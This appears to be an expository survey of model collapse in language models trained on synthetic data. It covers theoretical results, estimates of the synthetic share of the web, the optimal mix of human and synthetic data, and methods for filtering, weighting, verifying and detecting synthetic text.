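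Estimating a mean shows how even a small share of model-generated data can limit the benefit of more data. Suppose a share p of N training numbers comes from a generator whose mean is wrong by a fixed amount b. The pooled average is wrong by pb on average, however large N becomes, and its expected squared error is about p²b² + σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of the numbers. With σ = 1, b = 0.1 and p = 10%, the fixed part of the error is 0.0001, which equals the random part at 10,000 examples. Beyond that point, more data from the same mixture helps little. With p = 1%, the two parts are equal at a million examples. With only human data, the error would keep falling as N grows.

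Three assumptions separate this result from the reassuring one:

| Assumption | Accumulation avoids collapse | Strong collapse |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as collapse | The error grows without limit over generations | The error stays above what human data would give |
| The generator's error | Random, and smaller when its training set is larger | Systematic, so more samples do not remove it |
| What grows | The number of generations | The amount of data, at a fixed synthetic share |

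The two results are compatible because mixing in clean data can make a model much better than one trained on synthetic data alone and still leave it worse than one trained on human data alone. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, list what appears to be the same 2025 paper by Dohmatob and colleagues among the proofs that mixing in clean data mitigates collapse.

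For language models, the assumption about the generator's error is probably the most important one. The errors described in earlier sections are mostly systematic. Generators repeat the same contradictions, leave out the same unlikely words and give the same wrong answers as other models, so a larger sample does not average these errors away. The comparison with human data is less realistic, because a developer may have no more good human text to add. The synthetic text then only has to improve on the human text already available, and in pre-training on rewritten web pages it often did.

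### One human data point per generation

In May 2026, several outlets, including Live Science in *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, reported that a single human-made data point prevents collapse even if all the other data are synthetic. These reports were based on a paper by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, which appeared in *Physical Review Letters* and as the preprint *Lost in Retraining* (2025).

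Exponential families are a class of simple probability distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. When a model from one of these families is repeatedly fitted to its own samples by maximum likelihood, the usual method, its expected average after the next generation equals its present average. Random fluctuations still move the average up or down. If the average has an upper and a lower limit, it eventually reaches a state from which no sample can move it. For example, if the first sample is 30% As and 70% Bs, the loop ends with only As 30% of the time and only Bs otherwise.

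Jangjoo and colleagues show that outside data can prevent this. If every generation trains on m points from an outside distribution q as well as M synthetic points, the parameters θ settle into a stable distribution proportional to exp(−2m·KL(q‖θ)), where KL(q‖θ) is the KL divergence between q and the model. This holds for m = 1 even as M grows without limit.

The press accounts omit that the loop needs a new outside point in every generation, not one in total, and that the result does not guarantee accuracy. For a Gaussian mean, m human points per generation leave an error variance of σ²/(2m), so one point leaves σ²/2 and ten leave σ²/20. With M = 1,000, σ²/2 is 500 times the first generation's error of σ²/1,000. Replacement without any human data would take about 500 generations to reach that error, so the single point would make almost no difference over the first ten generations.

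King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that one data point could prevent collapse "in all cases". The preprint qualifies this claim, because the effect depends on the model and on the outside data. It also shows that a prior, which pulls the parameters towards expected values, sometimes prevents collapse on its own. With a Poisson model and an exponential prior, however, the mean still falls to zero unless outside data are added. According to King's College London, the team also found a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks.

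The result also assumes that each model samples from its own distribution unchanged. Engineers usually lower the temperature, which shifts every generation towards likely output instead of only adding unbiased noise. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that, under such sampling, one output comes to dominate the data, and that this still holds when a limited amount of outside data is added in each generation.

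### Several models in one loop

Text on the web comes from many models, and each may be trained on the others' output. Wu, Zhou and Su represent this as a graph, with an arrow from one model to another if the second is trained on the first one's output. The stable sources are human data sources and models that no longer change, which have no incoming arrows.

A model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does any model that trains on that output, even if it also has a stable source. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, and model B trains half on human data and half on A's output. B's average inherits half of A's error, and so a quarter of the variance of that error. A's error variance grows without limit, so B's does too. A model avoids this if everything it learns from leads back, directly or through other models, to a stable source.

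This refines the idea that a model needs only some human data. It also explains why training on the output of a fixed, stronger generator need not lead to collapse, since a generator that no longer changes is a stable source. Wu, Zhou and Su count a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of human data. Their proofs cover linear regression and a wider class of statistical estimators, and their experiments used small image sets, so the graph is a useful guide for language models but has not been proven to apply to them. They also cite *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), an earlier study of linear regression, as suggesting that models all trained on one another's output can improve but also become more alike.

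### Which parts of language and skill change

The theory describes the size of the error but not which abilities get worse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) borrowed predictions from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. They ran ten generations with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, starting from 50,000 human-written passages. In each generation, they fine-tuned the original base model on text from the previous generation, so errors could pass only through the data.

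One measure Guo and colleagues used was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical structures. It rose to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When repeated training started from artificially regular text instead, compositionality rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33, so the initial rise was probably not just the removal of noise from human text. Guo and colleagues argue that repeated learning first favours regular, easily learned patterns and then simplifies the language until it expresses less. An engineer who checked the text after three generations could therefore mistake early collapse for an improvement.

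Compositionality was sustained by keeping the 70% of passages most useful for tasks such as question answering, but not by keeping a random 70%. The study's use of the Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply word frequencies fall from common to rare words, is less convincing. The study treats a lower exponent as a sign of a narrower vocabulary, but a lower exponent ordinarily means a flatter distribution.

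Repeated training on model output does not necessarily degrade a model. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a theoretical study of networks much simpler than language models, found that chains of learners could settle on a stable, structured data set. The paper notes that its approach still has to be extended to nonlinear networks.

Luo and colleagues studied how repeated training on synthetic data affects a model's individual skills. In each round, a model wrote new problems, a stronger outside model checked the answers, and they fine-tuned the same base model on all the data accumulated so far. To find out which skills a model had mastered, they applied a statistical method from educational testing to its right and wrong answers on GSM8K. After this training, Llama 3 8B was better at skills it was already good at, such as handling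 money and data, and worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling.

Average scores can hide this. In tests with other models, Self-Instruct, a standard way of generating training problems, raised Qwen 3 4B's average over four reasoning benchmarks from 71.10 to 71.45, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 46.32 to 46.70. Accumulation kept the average from falling, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues would predict, but their theory does not cover how skills are distributed within that average. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model without guidance writes too many problems of the kinds it can already solve. When they generated problems aimed at the weak skills, Qwen's average rose to 72.86, compared with 71.92 for training on human data.

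Luo and colleagues also report skill profiles for other models and data sets, but a language model helped label each problem, so labelling errors could distort the estimates. Still, the pattern agrees with the review by Xie and Hu, who describe models that improve on common cases and deteriorate on rare ones. They also say that collapse is generally considered irreversible, but this holds only while models train solely on the output of earlier models, because developers who still have the original corpus can train a new model on it.

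### How much of the web is synthetic

How far these findings apply depends on how much synthetic text reaches training sets. The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, and ran the text through Open Pangram, a model that detects AI writing. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. Among pages with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35%.

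Detector error affects both figures. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, almost all of which must have been false alarms, so a similar rate today would account for about one percentage point of the 10%. It agreed with Pangram's commercial model on 96% of pages, but most pages are clearly human-written, so the two would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged the same share of pages, it follows from these two numbers that more than a third of the pages flagged by one were not flagged by the other. The trend is therefore more reliable than the classification of any single page.

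Another weakness of the 35% figure is that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. That leaves at most about 1,500 pages in the July sample, and Pew Research Center warns that they are not a random subset. Sites that add dates automatically, such as blogs and news sites, may use AI more or less than the rest of the web.

Pew compares its result with that of Dolezal and colleagues (2026), who drew on the Internet Archive for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. AI had written or helped write roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025, according to the paper's abstract as quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026). The two figures match partly by coincidence, because they are a year apart and count different things. In Pew's own data, the share of flagged .com pages rose from 6.6% in the second half of 2025 to 9.4% in the first half of 2026.

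Dolezal and colleagues also found that more AI text was associated with less variety of meaning and more positive sentiment, but not with a significant loss of factual accuracy or stylistic variety. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar split inside models, whose stories became more alike in content but not in wording.

A crawl in which 10% of pages are synthetic is closer to accumulation than to replacement, since most of the old human web is still there. The theory of strong collapse is therefore the more relevant warning. In its simple version, the harm grows with the synthetic share and with the generators' shared errors. The synthetic share is higher among new pages, which a developer needs for recent facts. It also varies by source. About 1% of .edu and .gov pages showed signs of AI, compared with 4.6% of .org pages. These figures are shares of pages, not tokens, and many flagged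 pages mix human and machine writing, so they do not directly give the synthetic share of a training set.

### What lost tails would do to robustness

A model can lose rare content and still do well on an ordinary test, because rare content makes up little of the test. Robustness depends much more on rare content, because the examples that break a shortcut are rare. If they were common, the shortcut would not predict the label.

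This example returns to the film reviews and assumes that 90% of reviews mentioning a festival are favourable and 10% are hostile. For simplicity, it also assumes that the verdict depends on one word, that every generation learns the proportions perfectly, and that each samples at temperature 0.7. The odds of a favourable verdict are then raised to the power 1/0.7 in every generation. The table shows the share of hostile festival reviews for different amounts of new human text in each generation.

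| New human text in each generation | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Without new human text, hostile festival reviews almost vanish within three generations, and the word "festival" almost perfectly predicts a favourable review. Including 10% new human text keeps hostile reviews from vanishing, but only about an eighth of the original number remain. A classifier trained on such data could still label about 90% of human festival reviews correctly by calling them all favourable, but its worst-group accuracy, measured on the hostile reviews, would be zero.

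Repeated training on model output would probably reduce resistance to noise in a similar way. Language models rarely misspell words, so each generation of synthetic text would contain fewer typos and odd phrasings for the next model to learn from. Models would also generalise worse to unfamiliar sources that resemble a small part of the human corpus, such as a dialect or a specialist forum.

The main experiments did not test these predicted effects. Shumailov et al. and Gerstgrasser et al. measured loss in distribution, on text of the same kind as the original data. Luo et al. came closer with skill profiles that separate weak abilities from strong ones. A direct test would run the training loop for several generations and score every model on challenge sets such as HANS, on misspelt inputs and on text from other sources.

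## How much synthetic text to use, and how to filter it

The right amount of synthetic text depends mainly on how much human text an engineer has and how large the synthetic text's systematic errors are. A calculation with two averages shows the trade-off.

### Combining two averages

Suppose an engineer estimates an average from n human samples with variance σ². The engineer also has m independent synthetic samples with the same variance, but their average is off by a fixed amount b, the bias. If the synthetic average gets the weight w and the human average gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is

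E(w) = (1 − w)²σ²/n + w²(σ²/m + b²).

The human average alone has error A = σ²/n, and the synthetic average alone has error B = σ²/m + b². The derivative of E is 2wB − 2(1 − w)A, which is zero at w = A/(A + B). At this weight, the error is AB/(A + B), which is lower than both A and B. The next table uses σ² = 1, n = 100 and m = 1,000. Pooling merges the samples and weights them equally, so the synthetic average gets a weight of 91% whatever its bias.

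| Bias b | Human only | Synthetic only | Pooled | Best w | Error at best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 91% | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0110 | 0.0092 | 48% | 0.0052 |
| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0410 | 0.0340 | 20% | 0.0080 |

At b = 0.2, pooling more than triples the error, while the right weight still gives a small gain. The 1,000 synthetic samples are equivalent to 1/B human samples, which is 91 at b = 0.1 and 24 at b = 0.2. Even an unlimited supply would be equivalent to only σ²/b² human samples, or 100 and 25 respectively.

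An engineer who can only pool real and synthetic data should limit the number of synthetic samples. At b = 0.1, the pooled error is lowest, at 0.0075, with 100 synthetic samples, and rises if more are added.

The example leaves out several difficulties. The engineer doesn't know b, and 100 human samples are too few to estimate it, because the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.10. Texts from one generator repeat each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent samples. In a classifier, the bias also varies between inputs and may be largest on rare ones. The calculation measures error against the human source. If the test data come from elsewhere, the human samples are biased too, and synthetic text could be closer to the target.

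### Theories of the best mixture

The U-shaped curve also appears in more general models. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) derives it for kernel regression and finds it in tests on photographs and brain scans, though not on text. In its formula, the best number of synthetic samples grows roughly as N^0.75 to N^0.78, where N is the number of human samples. With ten times as much human data, the best amount of synthetic data is only about six times as large, so the best ratio of synthetic to human data falls as the human dataset grows.

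Their general bound uses Wasserstein distance to measure the gap between human and synthetic data, and assumes that the model's output changes only gradually with its input. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) shows that such an assumption matters, because without limits on the kind of model, error on real data may not fall to zero even when the Wasserstein distance does. The attacks of Xu and colleagues showed that text classifiers can change their answer when one word changes, so a model may still learn the wrong rule from synthetic text that is close to human text by this measure.

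"Golden ratio" weighting comes from a different problem, in which a developer trains a new model in every round. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, assume that each round brings n new human samples and m samples from the previous model, and that the developer no longer has the older human data. Let v be the weight on the human data. For an average, the long-run error E satisfies

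E = v²σ²/n + (1 − v)²(E + σ²/m),

because the synthetic samples inherit the previous model's error. With k = n/m, the error is lowest at v = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, where it equals vσ²/n. If n and m are equal, v is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The table gives errors as multiples of σ²/n, the error from the new human data alone.

| Synthetic samples per human sample | Best weight on human data | Error at best weight | Error when pooled |
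|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Pooling is always worse, but only slightly when the amounts are equal. The synthetic samples help only because the previous model retains information from human data that the developer has discarded. A developer who keeps all the human data gets an error of σ²/(nt) after t rounds, which is eventually lower than the error from any fixed weight. He and colleagues say that their setting matters most when a developer cannot keep old data, for example because of privacy law. Their analysis also leaves out systematic bias, which would call for more weight on human data.

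*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) found the same best weight on real data, 0.618, for models with enough parameters to fit their training data exactly. The best weight was at least one half in all its settings, which pair each batch of real responses with a synthetic one.

By contrast, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concluded that the best weight on synthetic data is about zero. The calculation with two averages gives a similar answer when human data are plentiful. With 10,000 human samples and b = 0.1, the best w is about 1%.

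### Experiments that vary the share

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (October 2024) tested different shares of synthetic data on four fact-verification and four question-answering data sets. They used GPT-3.5 to write the synthetic examples, which were labelled claims or questions with answers, from human-written passages. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of constant size, gradually replacing human examples with synthetic ones.

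Accuracy fell only slightly until 90% of the examples were synthetic, then dropped sharply. Replacing 2.5% of a purely synthetic set with human examples, usually 125 out of 5,000, improved results on every data set.

The 90% threshold may depend on the number of human examples rather than their share, since a set of 5,000 that is 90% synthetic still contains 500 human examples. All the test data came from the same sources as the human training data, so the experiment did not test transfer. Ashok and May also warn that GPT-3.5 may have been trained on most of the data sets, which would favour the synthetic examples.

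They also estimated that matching the gain from 200 human examples would take more than 17,000 synthetic ones on WANLI and about 200,000 on FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories. These figures come from a curve in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of synthetic examples. If doubling that number adds one point of accuracy, a one-point measurement error doubles or halves the estimate, so only the order of magnitude is informative.

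Later studies confirm the value of human examples but not that a 90% synthetic share is safe. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on stories and long texts, replacing 10% of the human data with synthetic text raised the loss on human text. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) likewise found that models did worse in pre-training as the synthetic share rose, and proposed editing individual tokens of human text instead. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with unfiltered web text, by contrast, the best mix contained about 30% clean paraphrases. Pecher and colleagues found that synthetic examples stopped helping after about 100, and that results varied less between runs with human examples.

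Replacing a moderate share of human training examples with synthetic ones can help models generalise. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) did this for natural language inference, and scores on ordinary out-of-distribution tests rose by 2.6 to 3.7 points. On challenge sets, the same mixtures mostly did worse than human data alone, except when the prompt asked for long and complex examples. Those examples raised scores by up to 2.8 points for two of the models.

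### The same budget for human and synthetic data

Comparing equal numbers of human and synthetic examples ignores their difference in price, so Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues compared them at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?* (November 2026). They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each on preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. They priced a human example at $1.30 and a synthetic one at 1 to 2 cents. A language model judged how often each trained model's answer beat a reference answer.

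Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gains levelled off. Human data matched or beat it on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only when spending reached $13,000. On summarisation, human data never caught up. Small amounts of human data could even make a model worse. Qwen 2.5 7B won 41% of summarisation comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human examples and 53% after training on 12,000.

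At $13,000, mixtures of human and synthetic data did no better than the best single source. Llama trained on mixtures won 52% to 56% of summarisation comparisons, against 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. A weighted average of two sources can't be worse than both, so the calculation with two averages doesn't describe this kind of training. The mixtures may have taught conflicting styles. Banerjee and colleagues merged the data without weighting the examples, so the result is evidence against simple pooling but not against weighting. The test measured which answers were preferred on familiar tasks, not robustness.

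At these prices, the 17,000 synthetic examples that Ashok and May estimated for WANLI would cost about $170, and the 200 human ones $260. For FairyTaleQA, the synthetic examples would cost about $2,000. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but it shows that neither source is always cheaper.

### Removing duplicates and doubtful labels

Filtering can reduce repetition and bias in a synthetic set. Engineers usually begin with checks that need little compute. For questions about the condition of industrial equipment, *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025) removed examples that were too long and the 5% whose embeddings lay closest to a neighbour's. It then used a language model to grade the rest on two five-step scales, and dropped the "very easy" questions and the "poor" or "very poor" answers. Removing a fixed 5% is crude because the share is the same whether a set has many duplicates or none.

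Generated labels can be checked against known answers. *R3* (2025), which trains models to grade text, began with about 20,000 examples and discarded those whose generated grade differed from the true one, leaving 14,000. It then removed the examples that a small model graded correctly in all five attempts, leaving 4,000. This second step limits the first step's bias towards easy examples.

The study of natural language inference used a stricter rule, "if in doubt, discard". This validation step helped most with the long and complex examples, raising scores on challenge sets by 2.3 points. Generators probably mislabel hard examples most often.

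Mathematical problems have no human label to compare against. Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, used the trained model's own success rate instead:

1. Fine-tune Gemma 2 9B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems.
2. Have the larger Gemma 2 27B write variations of these problems, each with an answer.
3. Have the fine-tuned model attempt each new problem 16 times.
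4. Keep the problem if between 10% and 90% of the attempts match the intended answer, which means 2 to 14 of the 16.
5. Fine-tune on the kept problems, using the successful attempts as solutions.

In experiments by Havrilla and colleagues, training on synthetic problems raised accuracy on MATH from 38% to 47%. On the harder AIME competition, the share of problems solved in at least one of 96 attempts rose from 20% to 25%. Much of the gain may come from training on about ten times as many problems. When the researchers compared filters at a fixed dataset size, choosing harder problems improved in-distribution results. Choosing problems that covered a wider range of skills didn't improve those results, but it helped on out-of-distribution problems when the model had many attempts.

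### Verification from outside

The self-check in *SPARQ* adds no knowledge that the two models lack, but a stronger model or a person can. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed what happens when such a verifier accepts or rejects each synthetic example over many rounds. For linear regression, it proved that filtering lowers the random error at first, but that the model eventually converges to the verifier's beliefs, including any mistaken ones.

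Suppose the true value is 0, the model's first estimate is −0.5 and the verifier's estimate is 0.3. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between model and verifier, the model's estimate is about −0.03 after four rounds, very close to the true value. With more rounds, it passes 0 and settles at 0.3. Engineers should therefore measure progress on human data and stop the rounds when progress ends.

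Yi and colleagues also tested the loop on news summaries:

1. Fine-tune SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of the training set.
2. Have it summarise the training articles.
3. Score each summary by its word overlap with the human summary, and keep the best eighth.
4. Retrain on the kept summaries and repeat.

Over 15 rounds, the model retrained on filtered summaries improved and then levelled off, while the one retrained on unfiltered summaries made no clear progress. But the verifier had the human summary of every article, and a team with those summaries could train on them directly. The experiment therefore shows how much a nearly perfect verifier could add, not how much a realistic one would.

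### Resampling and weighting

Engineers can also keep every example but change how much each one counts. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, did this for data of unknown origin:

1. Train a detector that gives each text a probability q of being machine-written.
2. Give the text a weight proportional to (1 − q)^c, where c is at least 1 and corrects the detector's bias towards "machine".
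3. Draw 1.5 times as many texts as the pool holds, with replacement and in proportion to the weights, using no text more than ten times.
4. Fine-tune on the sample, generate new text and repeat.

With c = 2, a text with q = 0.5 gets 25 times the weight of one with q = 0.9. After nine rounds, resampling gave lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than training on the whole pool, by 4% to 26% for GPT-2 and by 1.5% to 3.6% for SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters. With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, resampling also did better than training on the human text alone. The larger sample means more training steps, which may explain part of these gains.

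The detector correctly classified 95% of texts from familiar sources, but 86% of texts from new sources and a new generator. Its errors matter most for human text that looks machine-written, because resampling makes such text rarer.

If it is known which examples are synthetic, a few hundred human examples can be used to weight them. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, trained one classifier on 200 to 400 human examples, then used it to weight GPT-3.5's examples while training a second. The weight is P′(y | x)/P(y | x), where P′ is the first classifier's probability for the example's label and P is the second classifier's current probability for it. If P′ is 0.9 and P is 0.6, the weight is 1.5. If P′ is 0.1 and P is still 0.6, the weight is 0.17, so a label that disagrees with the human data has little effect.

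| Training data | Financial sentiment | Irony | Paraphrase detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–400 human examples | 78.1 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| Synthetic, unweighted | 77.4 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
| Synthetic, weighted | 82.7 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Full human set | 84.7 | 68.8 | 80.9 |

The weights correct the distribution of labels given the text, p(y | x), but not the distribution of texts. The derivation assumes that the generator already writes the right mix of texts, but the evidence on variety makes this doubtful.

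### Filters that remove hard examples

All these filters select examples by whether a model gives the same label, assigns them a high probability or can solve them. They tend to remove the unusual examples that robustness depends on, even when the labels are right.

Suppose a synthetic set has 100 reviews that mention a festival, 90 favourable and 10 hostile, all correctly labelled. The filter is a classifier that has partly learned to treat the word "festival" as a sign of praise. It agrees with 95% of the favourable labels but only 40% of the hostile ones, so about 86 favourable and 4 hostile reviews remain. The hostile share has fallen from 10% to about 4.5%, so "festival" predicts praise more reliably in the filtered set, even though all the labels were correct.

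When Yi and colleagues filtered images of handwritten digits, their verifier similarly rejected a disproportionate share of the kinds of image that were harder to generate. They had already kept the best 10% for each digit separately, because easy digits would otherwise have dominated. Applying a threshold within each group protects the groups that an engineer can identify, but not rare cases inside them.

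Havrilla and colleagues found that difficult but solvable problems were more likely to be invalid, so removing only the easy examples leaves a higher proportion of errors. The model also never solved most of the generated problems, and a success rate of zero doesn't show whether a problem is hard or impossible. As with selection by data maps, difficulty alone doesn't show whether an example is useful.

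Reading a sample of rejected examples is a practical way to see whether a filter removes mostly errors or mostly rare, correct examples. NVIDIA's open-source pipeline, described in *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), keeps rejected records together with the checks they failed, so an engineer can sample the rejections from each check.

### Finding synthetic text in a corpus

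Weighting human text more heavily requires knowing which text people wrote. Web corpora rarely record this, and keeping the old human data doesn't help identify which new pages people wrote.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi et al., 2026) scores whole corpora instead of single documents, so that errors on individual texts partly cancel out. It measures vocabulary variety, how steeply the frequency of rare word sequences falls, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. They tend to disagree less about machine-written text. The score is the distance between these three measurements and their averages in text from before the spread of language models, adjusted for how much the measurements normally vary and correlate.

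The score ranked corpora by their degree of contamination, and did so nearly as well when the synthetic text came from held-out families of generators. False alarms were harder to control. A simple threshold flagged clean corpora about four times as often as intended. Setting the threshold from separate clean samples for each field brought the rate close to the intended level. Field-specific thresholds matter because legal, clinical and programming text is naturally repetitive.

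Detecting synthetic text did not lead to better models in these tests. Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from contamination in a small fine-tuning experiment, so there was no lost accuracy for pruning to recover. Removing more text than was synthetic risked discarding useful human data. The generators were small and the corpora didn't come from repeated training, so a larger test could give a different result.
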